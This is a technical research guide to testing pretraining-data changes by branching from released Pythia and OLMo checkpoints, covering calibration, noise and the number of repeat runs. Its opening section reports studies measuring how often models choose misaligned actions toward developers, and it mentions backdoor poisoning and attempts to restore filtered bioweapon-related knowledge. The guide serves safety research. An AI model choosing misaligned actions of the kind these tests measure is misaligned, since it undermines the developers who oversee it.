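| Model | No added documents | Throughout | Midtraining | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.7% | 50.8% | 67.2% | 73.5% |
| After post-training, no system prompt | 34.9% | 26.9% | 44.6% | 45.7% |

Bad examples throughout training made the base model slightly worse than the control but the finished assistant better. Adding them only late in training made both worse. A test that restarted from a late checkpoint would therefore have shown harm to the assistant, even though bad examples throughout training improved it. The researchers suggest that early exposure to undesirable behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. This would fit the poor result for safe-only text in Sam and colleagues' base models.

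That explanation is still uncertain, because the models with documents throughout also trained on their data in a different order from the control. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind, and the paper's standard errors reflect changes in prompt wording, not differences between runs. The 8-point improvement from bad examples may partly come from chance or data order. It also followed an odd change early in midtraining, when this model's misalignment rate fell sharply although the share of bad examples in its data stayed the same.

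The final-stage results are also limited because the control was not trained on the extra billion tokens, so the comparison includes any effect of the additional ordinary data. A better control would have gone through the same stage with ordinary text in place of the synthetic documents.

The researchers tested the models every 2,000 steps of midtraining, or about 8.4 billion tokens, and the misalignment rates generally settled well before the end. This suggests that the effect of the dose may level off, and that a smaller dose might have been enough. But midtraining also taught the models the test's multiple-choice format, so some of the early change may come from learning how to answer.

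### The missing comparison for filtering

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering text about dangerous biology out of training data. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion of midtraining data. The stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The weaker filter ran a classifier on those documents and kept the ones labeled harmless.

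The filters worked well. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the filtered models scored 34.0% to 36.8%. On a harder version that doesn't show the model the options side by side, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered models scored 24.4% to 26.8%. Random guessing would score 25%.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data in both stages for every filtered model, trying all four combinations of the stronger and weaker filter. The results therefore give an *E*(0) for filtering but nothing to compare it with. They can't show how much of the knowledge, if any, filtering only the midtraining data would remove.

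Another researcher could fill this gap by training the released unfiltered checkpoint on 50 billion filtered tokens. O'Brien and colleagues put a complete run at about 15,600 H100 hours, so this training should take about an eleventh of that, or 1,400 hours. Filtering the data should add much less compute.

O'Brien and colleagues did run a test in the opposite direction. They trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers like those they had removed, to see whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, far longer than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Adding relevant text late therefore did not make up for its absence earlier.

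The result was very different for documents about AI behaviour, where a late dose of similar size cut the base model's misalignment rate from 45% to about 1%. The biology training used a learning rate about a tenth as high but made 10,000 updates, compared with roughly 240 in the final stage of *Alignment Pretraining*, so larger updates probably don't explain the difference. It may instead arise because choosing the better of two actions needs a general tendency that many documents repeat, while answering virology questions needs many separate facts.

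O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is reliable for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, a branch fraction that works for one kind of outcome may not work for the other.

### The results by branch fraction

The next table compares each late start with a start at step 0 on the same test. "Larger" means the late start changed the outcome more in the intended direction, and "smaller" means the late start changed it less. The percentages are *E*(*f*) as a share of *E*(0). The 0.9 column includes the midtraining starts at 0.91.

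| Outcome | *f* = 0.2 | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.6 | *f* = 0.9 | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues: less personal information | – | smaller | – | smaller still | – |
| Sam and colleagues: base and instruction-trained models, ordinary sampling | larger | – | larger | – | – |
| The same, SafeBeam | smaller | – | smaller | – | – |
| The same study: GCG attack, SafeBeam | larger | – | larger | – | – |
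| *Alignment Pretraining*: good examples, base model | – | – | – | 109% | 123% |
| The same, after post-training, no system prompt | – | – | – | 49% | 91% |
| The same, with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt | – | – | – | 81% | 100% |
| The same study: bad examples, after post-training | – | – | – | opposite sign | opposite sign |

None of these studies tested a start between 0 and 0.2, where an early branch would begin. They also didn't test starts between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 0.6 and 0.9, and no study covers both an early and a very late start. The pronoun experiment on Pythia doesn't help here because it had only late branches and no from-scratch model.

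A later start doesn't always mean a smaller effect, so a researcher can't fill these gaps by drawing a line from *E*(0) down to zero at the end of training. With ordinary sampling, the effect in Sam and colleagues' base models first grew as the start moved later. It must have fallen again eventually, because a start at the very end adds no safety data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the effect on the assistant was weaker for midtraining than for the stage after it. The first pattern comes from a clean prefix and the second from a change in how concentrated the documents were, so an ordinary branch may show neither.

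The three designs also lack the combination that matters most here, an early start from a released checkpoint. Korbak and colleagues branched from their own ordinary checkpoints, but no earlier than halfway through training. Sam and colleagues started early enough, but after an initial period of training on safe text. The late models in *Alignment Pretraining* branched from a released checkpoint, but only after nine tenths of base-model training.

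Testing the missing early values would take the least compute in Korbak and colleagues' setup. By the usual estimate, one of their full runs takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a little over two H100 hours at the speed assumed earlier for Pythia. Small models often use the hardware less efficiently, so the actual time could be several times longer. Even then, a university group could run starts at 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with five random seeds each, which would also show how much of the difference between starts is chance.

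## Choosing the branch point

There are no safety results for starts between 0 and 0.2, so a researcher has to find a suitable early branch point for each data change. The approach that takes the least compute is to survey the released checkpoints, which needs no training, and then calibrate on a small model from the same suite before choosing the branch point for the large one.

### Surveying the released checkpoints

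A good branch point comes before the target behaviour appears and before the model has trained on much of the relevant text. To find one, the researcher tests perhaps twenty released checkpoints for the behaviour and counts the relevant documents the model had trained on by each one.

The tests take little compute. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) analysed 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and 20 of Olmo 3 7B in about six hours on Apple graphics hardware. Most of the checkpoints should come from the start of training, where models change fastest. Averaging several neighbouring checkpoints is safer than relying on one, because a single reading can mislead. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that bias scores rose and fell between checkpoints of two older models, BERT and RoBERTa. In *The Birth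 of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) found that a small model's representation of gender passed through distinct phases.

When the data order is public, it is straightforward to count how often particular terms appeared before each checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues did this with Pythia's data tool. For OLMo, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) describes Batch Search, a tool that records every appearance of chosen terms in the training batches, and uses it to track 10,000 terms through about 2 trillion tokens. Keyword counts miss paraphrases, so running a classifier on a sample of the batches would be better for a topic such as deceptive AI.

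Developers usually shuffle their corpora, so about a tenth of the relevant documents come before a branch at 0.1. Counting them is mainly useful for finding the absolute number seen before the branch. Suppose one document in 100,000 concerns the topic and the average document has 1,000 tokens. At *f* = 0.1, a Pythia model has trained on about 300 such documents, and OLMo 2 1B on about 4,000. For some outcomes the absolute number matters more than the fraction, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency* gives another example from OLMo. The model was very likely to have a simple internal representation of the relationship between two terms after 41 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 7-billion-parameter run, if the terms had appeared together often enough.

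### When related behaviours appear

Several teams have already tracked biases or personas across released checkpoints, and their results can guide the survey.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked for persona vectors in Olmo 3 7B in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as evil or sycophancy. To find one, they had the model continue text about a character with the trait and text about a character without it. They kept only coherent continuations that expressed the intended trait, then subtracted the average activations without the trait from the average with it. Adding the vector to the model's activations while it writes should push its output towards the trait.

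Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, tested whether probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) could separate true from false statements, toxic from harmless text, and so on, at each of Amber's 360 checkpoints. Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, asked Pythia models for the gender of a person in a sentence. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examined questions such as which of two countries is larger. Models early in training answer these with a shortcut based on how frequent the names are.

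| What the researchers measured | Model | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency shortcut in comparisons | OLMo 2 1B | Within 200 steps (0.01%) for seven of nine tasks |
| Persona vectors | Olmo 3 7B | From 0.22% for the first traits; humour had barely appeared by the end |
| Separable truthfulness, toxicity and similar concepts | Amber | Early in pretraining, with fluctuations afterwards |
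| Better performance on "male" than "female" answers | Pythia 6.9B | After about step 80,000 (56%) |

The frequency shortcut appears before Ai2's first released checkpoint after step 0, so the researchers had to rerun the start of training to see it. OLMo 2 1B also learns most test facts within a few thousand steps. Branching before such early behaviours begin to appear saves almost no compute, so a researcher who requires a branch that early should train from scratch instead.

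The gender result shows why the survey needs both measurements. On Patel and colleagues' main measure, the gap between male and female answers was only 0.05 at about step 80,000 but 0.73 at the end of training. By this measure alone, a branch halfway through training would be early enough. But by then the model has trained on half of the corpus's gendered text, and some of what it learned may affect its answers later. A gap that appears late is therefore weak evidence that a late branch is safe.

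Persona vectors raise the opposite question, of how much an early onset matters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant, and they recommend intervening in the earliest stages of pretraining. But a model can have a vector for evil, and so be able to portray an evil character, without behaving that way by default. The vectors also changed a great deal after they first appeared. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't change any training data, so their results leave open whether a change at 5% or 10% would come too late.

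### Why a flat score can mislead

Dispositions are hard to measure in an early checkpoint because it may be unable to answer the questions. If a model can't follow a scenario about an AI system and its developers, it will choose between two actions more or less at random. Its score will stay flat whether it has learned nothing relevant or has learned something it can't yet express.

Test scores can stay near the floor until the end of pretraining. *How2Everything* (2026) includes a test that asks models to write the steps of everyday procedures. OLMo 2 1B scored 0.06 on it at step 20,000, 0.76 at step 190,000 (*f* = 0.1) and only 1.59 at the end of pretraining. After midtraining it scored 6.39. A researcher could not use this test to compare early checkpoints of that model, regardless of what the checkpoints had learned about procedures.

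Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, found that OLMo 1B kept learning something useful for one of their tasks throughout pretraining, although its score on the task stayed flat, even with worked examples in the prompt. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they fine-tuned each checkpoint on 6,000 examples of the task, later checkpoints scored higher than early ones.

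The researcher can survey a disposition the same way, by briefly fine-tuning every checkpoint on how to answer multiple-choice questions before testing it. The fine-tuning examples should concern neutral subjects, or they may teach the disposition itself. Rewording the test takes less compute than fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a character called Alex and had the model continue a story about what he would do, instead of giving it instructions. This format suits a model trained only to continue text.

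A finer measure can also help. Pythia-160M's accuracy on questions whose right answer was "female" stayed near zero throughout training. Patel and colleagues instead recorded the right answer's average position in the model's ranking of all possible next tokens, which changed considerably during training. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the finer measures showed a detectable change around step 80,000, but the stereotype score from the original pronoun experiment did not.

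Probes don't require the model to answer, so they work on very early checkpoints. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. For example, a model needs to represent the difference between toxic and harmless text both to produce toxic text and to avoid it. Probe accuracy can also reach its ceiling early and stop distinguishing between checkpoints, so *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* proposes a second measure.

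A base model's score may also be a poor guide to the assistant made from it. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the measured bias of Olmo 3 7B rose from 17.8% to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 51.5% by the end of post-training. If the question is about an assistant, the calibration runs need at least a short version of post-training before the final test.

None of these methods can prove that an early checkpoint has learned nothing relevant. The survey can rule out branch points that are clearly too late, but measuring how much the remaining exposure matters requires training branches.

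### Calibrating on a small model

For an experiment on Pythia 6.9B, the 160-million-parameter model is a reasonable choice for the calibration. The researcher trains one treated model from step 0 and others from branches at 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The nearest checkpoints are at steps 1,000, 7,000, 14,000, 36,000 and 71,000. With the released model as the control, the cost in full runs is

1 + 0.99 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.50 = 5.09

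By the usual rule for training compute, this is about 12% of one run of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The real share is probably 15% or more, because small models use the hardware less efficiently. For example, Biderman and colleagues' 410-million-parameter run took about a quarter more GPU hours than scaling down from the 6.9-billion run would predict. If the small model's optimizer states are missing, rerunning the control from step 0 can supply them at every branch point, which brings the total to 6.09 runs of the small model, or 14% by the same rule.

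The calibration saves compute only if the large experiment has enough arms. Branching *K* arms at fraction *f* saves *Kf* times the compute of one large run. The table gives the smallest number of 6.9-billion-parameter arms, all trained to the planned end, for which this saving exceeds the compute used for the calibration.

| Runs of each small model | Calibration cost (large runs) | Arms needed at *f* = 0.1 | At *f* = 0.25 | At *f* = 0.5 |
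|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

For one or two arms, training from scratch is usually a better use of money unless the survey suggests that a late branch might work. The researcher can also drop branch points of no practical interest from the survey. Five runs from step 0 and five from 10% of the way through training would use 22% as much compute as one large run.

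Repeats are necessary because two runs on the same data can give different scores. *PolyPythias* (2025) found training largely stable across random seeds, with some exceptions. Before training anything, a researcher can use its ten versions of Pythia-160M to measure how much the control score varies.

The OLMo 2 suite has no comparably small model. At the speed of Bordt and Pawelczyk's run, even one set of six calibration runs on the 1-billion-parameter model would take about 280,000 H100 hours. Testing changes to the whole data mixture takes much less compute with the models from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025). They range from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 14 sizes trained on each of 25 corpora. *DataDecide* set the training recipes with OLMo's own tools and released the models, checkpoints and data. For a switch between two of these corpora, the model treated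 from step 0 already exists, so the researcher only has to take early checkpoints of a model trained on one corpus and continue training them on the other. At 150 million parameters a full run has about 15 billion tokens, so all five branches would take roughly 85 H100 hours at the same speed. If the released files lack optimizer states, each branch will also need a short warm-up.

### Applying a tolerance

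Before looking at any results, the researcher decides how large an error is acceptable, for example 15% of *E*(0). The branch point is the latest fraction whose error is within that tolerance. Every earlier fraction should pass too, since an isolated pass at a late fraction may result from luck or from two opposite errors cancelling out.

It isn't enough that the branched and from-scratch effects show no significant difference. With noisy results, even very different effects would pass that test. The whole plausible range of the error has to lie within the tolerance. If *s*₀ and *s*ᶠ are the standard errors of the two treated models' average scores, a simple version of the range is

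*E*(0) − *E*(*f*) ± 2√(*s*₀² + *s*ᶠ²)

The control's noise doesn't appear here because both effects use the same control.

In this invented example, the data change raises the share of harmful requests that the model refuses from 30% in the control to 50% in the model treated from step 0. *E*(0) is therefore 20 points, and a tolerance of 15% is 3 points. Single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so each effect has a standard error of 1.6 points with one run of each treated model and about 0.7 points with five.

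| Branch fraction | Effect | Error | Range, five runs each | Within 3 points? | Range, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20.2 | −0.2 | −2.2 to 1.8 | yes | −4.7 to 4.3 |
| 0.05 | 19.6 | 0.4 | −1.6 to 2.4 | yes | −4.1 to 4.9 |
| 0.10 | 19.2 | 0.8 | −1.2 to 2.8 | yes | −3.7 to 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 17.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 to 4.2 | unclear | −2.3 to 6.7 |
| 0.50 | 13.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 to 8.5 | no | 2.0 to 11.0 |

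*All numbers are invented. Effects and errors are in percentage points, and both sets of ranges use the same effects to make them easier to compare.*

With five runs of each of the two models, the researcher would branch at 0.10. The measured error at 0.25 is also under 3 points, but the true error there could be as large as 4.2. Determining whether it is under 3 would take about 32 runs of each model.

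With one run each, the researcher has no basis for choosing any of the fractions. Every range extends beyond the tolerance, so no branch is clearly acceptable, though even the one at 0.50 might be. The researcher has to add runs, accept a larger error or train from scratch.

The number of runs needed depends on the run-to-run standard deviation σ and the tolerance *T* in points. Even if the true error is zero, each treated model needs at least

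*n* = 8σ² / *T*²

runs. In the example this is three. If *E*(0) were only 5 points, the same 15% tolerance would be 0.75 points and each model would need 37 runs. Calibration is therefore practical only for fairly large effects or precise measures. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores based on the probability of the right answer were often better than accuracy for predicting from small models which dataset would be best, partly because of lower noise.

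### Equal end points or equal doses

In the calibration described so far, every run stops at the same step and the changed data make up the same share of each branch's training data, so a later branch gets a smaller dose of them. This design is the right one for choosing a branch point because it measures the error a researcher will face when branching a large model in the same way. However, it can't show whether a weaker effect comes from the smaller dose or the later start. Sam and colleagues' comparison had the same problem.

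An equal-dose design keeps the number of added documents the same and packs them more densely into the remaining training. If the documents make up a share *p* of the data in the run from step 0, their share in the branch is

*p* / (1 − *f*)

With *p* = 1%, the share is 1.11% for a branch at 0.1, 1.33% at 0.25 and 2% at 0.5. If the effect is still weaker than when the change starts at step 0, a smaller dose can't be the reason. But the higher density may have its own effect, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate timing. This is a much bigger concern at 0.5, where the density doubles, than at 0.1, where it rises by about a tenth.

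An additional run from step 0 with fewer documents helps separate these influences. For a branch at 0.5, the extra run would include the documents at 0.5% throughout. It gets the same dose as the equal-end-point branch, so any difference between the two runs comes from timing or density. Comparing the extra run with the original run from step 0 shows how much the dose matters when the timing is the same.

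Verbatim memorisation in Pythia probably depends almost entirely on the dose. Biderman and colleagues found that memorised passages were spread evenly through the training data. The share of memorised passages that a branch loses should therefore roughly match the share of the dose it loses.

Equal doses are possible only when the change adds documents. If a filter already removes every document on a topic, the branch can't remove more to make up for the unfiltered data the model saw before the branch point. Rewriting every relevant passage and replacing the whole mixture have the same limitation. Extending these branches beyond the planned end of training would also change the total amount of training and the learning-rate schedule.

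### From 160 million parameters to a larger model

A fraction that works for Pythia-160M may be too late for a larger model. The best evidence on how well small experiments predict larger ones comes from comparisons of whole datasets. In Magnusson and colleagues' experiments, the better of two datasets at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion about 80% of the time. That figure covers only the direction of the difference, and a branch calibration also needs to predict its size.

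Training settings can also change the result. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of one dataset, and a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version did better. Training small models at an extremely low learning rate made them far better at predicting how 23 datasets would rank for a tuned 1-billion-parameter model. A branch calibration should instead keep the suite's own learning-rate schedule, because the schedule is one of the reasons early and late data have different effects.

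Some effects are weak or absent in small models. Biderman and colleagues found that in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on arithmetic and trivia questions began to depend on how often the relevant terms had appeared in the data, but only after step 65,000. Smaller models largely lacked this pattern. Patel and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B was more likely than the 160-million-parameter model to assume a gender when the sentence didn't specify one. The researcher would learn little about either effect from a calibration at 160 million parameters. If *E*(0) is near zero in the small model, the researcher needs a larger one.

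Testing a second model size would show whether the threshold changes with size. Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model is a good choice because its full training states are public. One treated run from step 0 and one branch starting 10% of the way through training would take about 28% as much compute as a full 6.9-billion-parameter run, not counting repeats.

Suppose a branch at 0.1 captures 96% of *E*(0) at 160 million parameters and 90% at 1 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 billion to 6.9 billion is about as large as the step from 160 million to 1 billion. If the trend continued, the branch would capture about 84% at 6.9 billion, just outside a 15% tolerance, so the researcher should branch earlier. If the results from the two small models instead agree within noise, 0.1 is a more reasonable choice, though the share captured could still change in larger models.

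### Starting points by type of data change

The best branch point also depends on what the researcher changes. Even when a branch only adds documents, the data the model saw before the branch can matter. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding favourable documents gave slightly lower misalignment rates when the earlier data had contained no discussion of AI. There is mixed evidence that such documents work when added much later, in midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites some work in which the effects persisted through reinforcement learning and other work in which they tended to disappear when the model was trained to reason.

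The fractions in the table are judgements based on the evidence so far. Researchers can use them to plan a calibration, or in place of one if they lack the resources to run it.

| Data change | Latest start to try first | Reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding documents | 0.1 | The branch loses only a tenth of the dose, and a very young model may learn little from the documents anyway. | Moderate for facts and skills. Weak for dispositions, where results vary with the test and the post-training. |
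| Filtering out a topic | Step 0 if affordable, otherwise 0.01 | The model has already learned from the unfiltered prefix, and the first documents on a topic may teach it the most. | Weak. Researchers have measured forgetting of particular texts, but nobody has compared different start times for a filter. |
| Rewriting or labelling text | 0.05 | The new version has to overcome what the model learned from the original. | Weak for early starts. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling from halfway worked less well than labelling from step 0, and the Pythia pronoun experiment had no from-scratch model. |
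| Changing the whole mixture | 0.01 to 0.05 | The change affects every skill, and early text may influence how the model learns from later text. | Moderate for code in small models, where Liu and colleagues' earliest start, at about 0.1, worked best with a high share of code. Weak for other mixtures and for starts before 0.1. |

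## Running the branch and its controls

After choosing a branch point, the researcher still has to change only the data and measure how much two runs differ when their data are the same. *Rewriting History* is a good guide to both tasks because Nadkarni and colleagues restarted OLMo 2 from checkpoints that were all less than half a percent of the way through training.

### From test questions to changed batches

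Nadkarni and colleagues started with the test and worked back to the data. Their main experiment used about 9,250 facts from the ParaRel collection, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. The model passes an item if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the other candidates. They tested a series of early checkpoints and counted a fact as learned at the first one that got it right, provided that all later ones also got it right up to step 10,000 for the 1-billion-parameter model and step 30,000 for the 7-billion one. This requirement removes many lucky guesses.

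They then chose short windows of training and took the facts the model had learned by the end of each. To find the documents that might have taught those facts, they searched the window's data for text that named both halves of a fact ("Ottawa" and "Canada"). In a more aggressive version, they also matched documents that named only one half. They replaced the matching documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch of training data. In the reverse experiment, they picked facts the model learned one checkpoint later and moved documents naming both halves forward into the window.

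| Model and window | Branch fraction | Replaced: both halves named | Replaced: either half named | Moved in to speed up learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, steps 1,500 to 2,000 | 0.08% | 2.9% | 24.0% | 3.2% |
| 1B, steps 2,500 to 3,000 | 0.13% | 4.7% | 35.0% | 1.3% |
| 7B, steps 2,000 to 2,150 | 0.22% | 2.2% | 43.7% | 9.9% |
| 7B, steps 3,000 to 3,150 | 0.32% | 0.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |

*The last three columns give shares of the documents in the window.*

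The share of tokens that changed was larger than the share of documents, often about twice as large, because long documents are more likely to contain both names. Removing 2.9% of the documents from the first window changed 6.1% of its tokens. Reporting only the number of documents can therefore understate the dose by half.

Each replacement also has to be about the same length as the document it replaces. Nadkarni and colleagues matched the token count exactly for more than 96% of the new documents. For the rest, which were slightly too long, they shifted the text that followed to the right and cut off the end of the sequence. Nearly all the unchanged text therefore stayed in its original place. Their branches stopped at the end of the window, so they could conveniently take replacements from the next stretch of data. A longer branch would train on those documents a second time, so it needs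 replacements from outside the planned training data.

They started each branch with the original optimizer state, learning-rate schedule and batch order. They trained five copies of the model on each version of the data, including the unchanged one.

### What changed in the models

Removing the documents that named both halves of a fact only partly prevented the model from learning it. When Nadkarni and colleagues removed every document that named either half, learning stopped completely at both model sizes and in all the windows. Adding documents early raised accuracy, but never to 100%, although the original run had learned all of these facts by the next checkpoint.

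Two further results suggest that the particular documents were responsible. Accuracy on all the other facts hardly moved, so the changes hadn't simply made the models worse. In another experiment, the replacement documents expressed the same kind of relation about other things, such as the capital of another country, and the effect was about the same as with unrelated replacements. The loss of the specific pair of names seems to have mattered, rather than the loss of text about capitals in general.

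For gender bias, they used sentences from WinoBias, as in the Pythia experiment, but asked the model which of two professions the pronoun referred to. They selected sentence pairs in which the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. In documents that mentioned those professions, they swapped the gender of the pronouns. A grammar parser helped with ambiguous words such as "his", which becomes "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his". With three runs per version, the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank in both models, for both male and female stereotypes. The reduction was larger in the smaller model, which had more bias at the start.

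The edits affected between 4.5% and 12.1% of the documents but at most 0.7% of the tokens. Training on the edited data for 150 or 500 steps still changed the model's answers, so token counts are a poor way to compare the strength of different kinds of data changes.

Multiple-choice questions were harder to match to documents because many don't contain a pair of names to search for. Nadkarni and colleagues tried two search methods. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question and its answer, giving rare words more weight. DPR uses trained models to turn the question and each document into lists of numbers, then compares the lists. The researchers replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question and again trained three copies of every version. The 1-billion model's windows were steps 1,000 to 1,500 for MMLU, a test of 57 school and professional subjects, and steps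 2,000 to 2,500 for the two science tests, OpenBookQA and SciQ. The 7-billion model's window was steps 2,000 to 2,150 for all three tests.

| Accuracy on the selected questions | MMLU | OpenBookQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, original data rerun | 89.8% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| 1B, BM25 documents replaced | 76.0% | 70.2% | 48.3% |
| 1B, DPR documents replaced | 86.0% | 78.0% | 59.4% |
| 7B, original data rerun | 84.8% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
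| 7B, BM25 documents replaced | 46.8% | 65.3% | 50.6% |
| 7B, DPR documents replaced | 57.1% | 70.0% | 55.0% |

These changes replaced 9.3% to 11.1% of the documents for MMLU, 3.5% to 6.6% for OpenBookQA and 10.5% to 21.3% for SciQ. BM25 had a larger effect than DPR in every case. It may well find more relevant text, but the documents it found were also longer. For SciQ in the smaller model, they made up 18.9% of the tokens, against 10.3% for DPR, so some of the difference in effect could come from the larger amount of retrieved text.

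Both methods also match documents that don't contain the answer. Nadkarni and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge samples of the matched documents. Depending on the test and the search method, it rated between 9.8% and 61.3% of them as containing enough information to answer the question. A person who checked some of the same documents agreed with it only moderately. A weak effect in such an experiment can therefore mean that the search missed the documents that mattered.

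### What a short window leaves open

The windows cover a period when the models learn quickly. By step 4,000, about 0.2% of the way through training, the 1-billion-parameter model already got right at least 80% of the items it would learn by step 10,000. By step 3,000, about 0.3% of the way through, the 7-billion-parameter model got right at least 80% of those it would learn by step 30,000. The 80% figures leave out what the models learned later, so they don't show that a finished model has most of its knowledge this early.

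A 500-step window is about 1/3,800 of the 1-billion-parameter model's planned run. Later batches presumably mention most of the same facts again, so a model that misses a fact in the window may learn it a little later. Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledge that changing so little data limits what their findings can show about a fully trained model.

They also chose items that the model was just about to learn, which is when a few documents are most likely to make a difference. This is sensible for testing whether some type of document contributes to learning, but the average item would probably respond less, so the measured effect is a poor estimate of *E*(0).

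The limits are stricter for dispositions, since models this early in training can't yet handle scenario tests. A training window this short could show whether certain stories change which words the model predicts after "the AI decided to", but not how the finished assistant would act.

### Why identical reruns differ

The noise that Nadkarni and colleagues found between identical runs probably comes from rounding. GPUs add many small numbers in an order that can vary, and the rounded sum depends on that order. On a machine that keeps only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

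Such differences are tiny at first, but training can amplify them. *The Butterfly Effect* describes experiments on small image networks that removed all other randomness and then disturbed one of two identical copies. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the copies reach clearly different solutions. Small disturbances had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training. A longer learning-rate warm-up and larger batches made training more stable, while the Adam algorithm made it less stable than plain gradient descent did.

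The 0.5% figure may not hold for language models. When the same researchers fine-tuned OLMo checkpoints on mathematics problems, longer pretraining sometimes made the models more sensitive to disturbances. The safest course is to measure the noise at the branch point by running the control more than once.

OLMo 2 1B offers a rough estimate without any training. A researcher can score the official model and Ai2's rerun of its early training at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, and take the differences *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃. Each difference contains the noise of two runs, so the standard deviation of a single run is roughly

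σ ≈ √((*d*₁² + *d*₂² + *d*₃²) / 6)

Differences of 1.0, −0.6 and 1.4 points would give an estimate of about 0.7 points. This estimate is crude because all three differences come from the same pair of runs. It suits a long branch better than a short one because those runs had at least 10,000 steps to diverge.

### When the released model will do

Using the released model as the control requires no extra training, and it is often good enough for detecting a large effect. The Pythia pronoun experiment used finished models as controls and resumed training with the complete training state and the developers' own code. Under those conditions, a rerun control would differ from the released model only by noise.

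The researcher should rerun the control in any of these cases:

- The restart used a new optimizer state or a warm-up that the original run didn't have.
- The hardware, numerical precision or software version differs, and a short replay on the original data doesn't reproduce the published loss.
- The branch stops at a step for which no released checkpoint exists.
- The expected effect is not much larger than the differences between reruns.
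- The researcher used the original run to select the test items.

The last case is easy to overlook, and the multiple-choice results show how large an error it can cause. Nadkarni and colleagues selected questions that one run had answered correctly, so that run scores 100% on them by definition. Copies retrained on the same data scored only 78% to 90%, because some of the original run's correct answers had depended on chance.

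Replacing the DPR documents for MMLU lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 86.0%. This is 14 points below the original run but only 3.8 points below the rerun control, so nearly three quarters of the apparent effect would have been an artefact of the selection.

The experiments that added documents early have the same problem in reverse. The original run got all of their questions wrong at the end of the window, but the rerun controls scored 12% to 21%. With DPR documents added for OpenBookQA, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.6%, which is below its rerun control's 15.2% but would look like a clear gain over the original run's zero. A researcher can avoid the problem without a rerun by selecting items on one run and using another run as the control, or by testing on all the items.

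If hardware is the only concern, replaying the original training up to the next released checkpoint is a check that takes less compute. If the replay closely matches that checkpoint in loss and on the planned test, this supports using released controls for the rest of the experiment, though it can't show that released and replayed controls are interchangeable for very small effects.

### How many repeats

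More runs lower the smallest effect that an experiment can detect. If single runs vary with standard deviation σ, and there are *n*ₜ treated runs and *n*ₖ controls, the smallest difference that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level is about

2.8 · σ · √(1/*n*ₜ + 1/*n*ₖ)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84, which sets the chance of detection at 80%. For σ = 2 points, it gives these values:

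| Treated runs | Equal number of rerun controls | One released control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 points | 7.9 points |
| 3 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 5.7 |

When the only control is a single released model, adding treated runs soon helps very little. The smallest detectable effect stays above 5.6 points however many treated runs there are, because averaging them doesn't reduce the noise in the control. Three treated runs and three control runs can detect a smaller effect than twenty treated runs compared with one released model.

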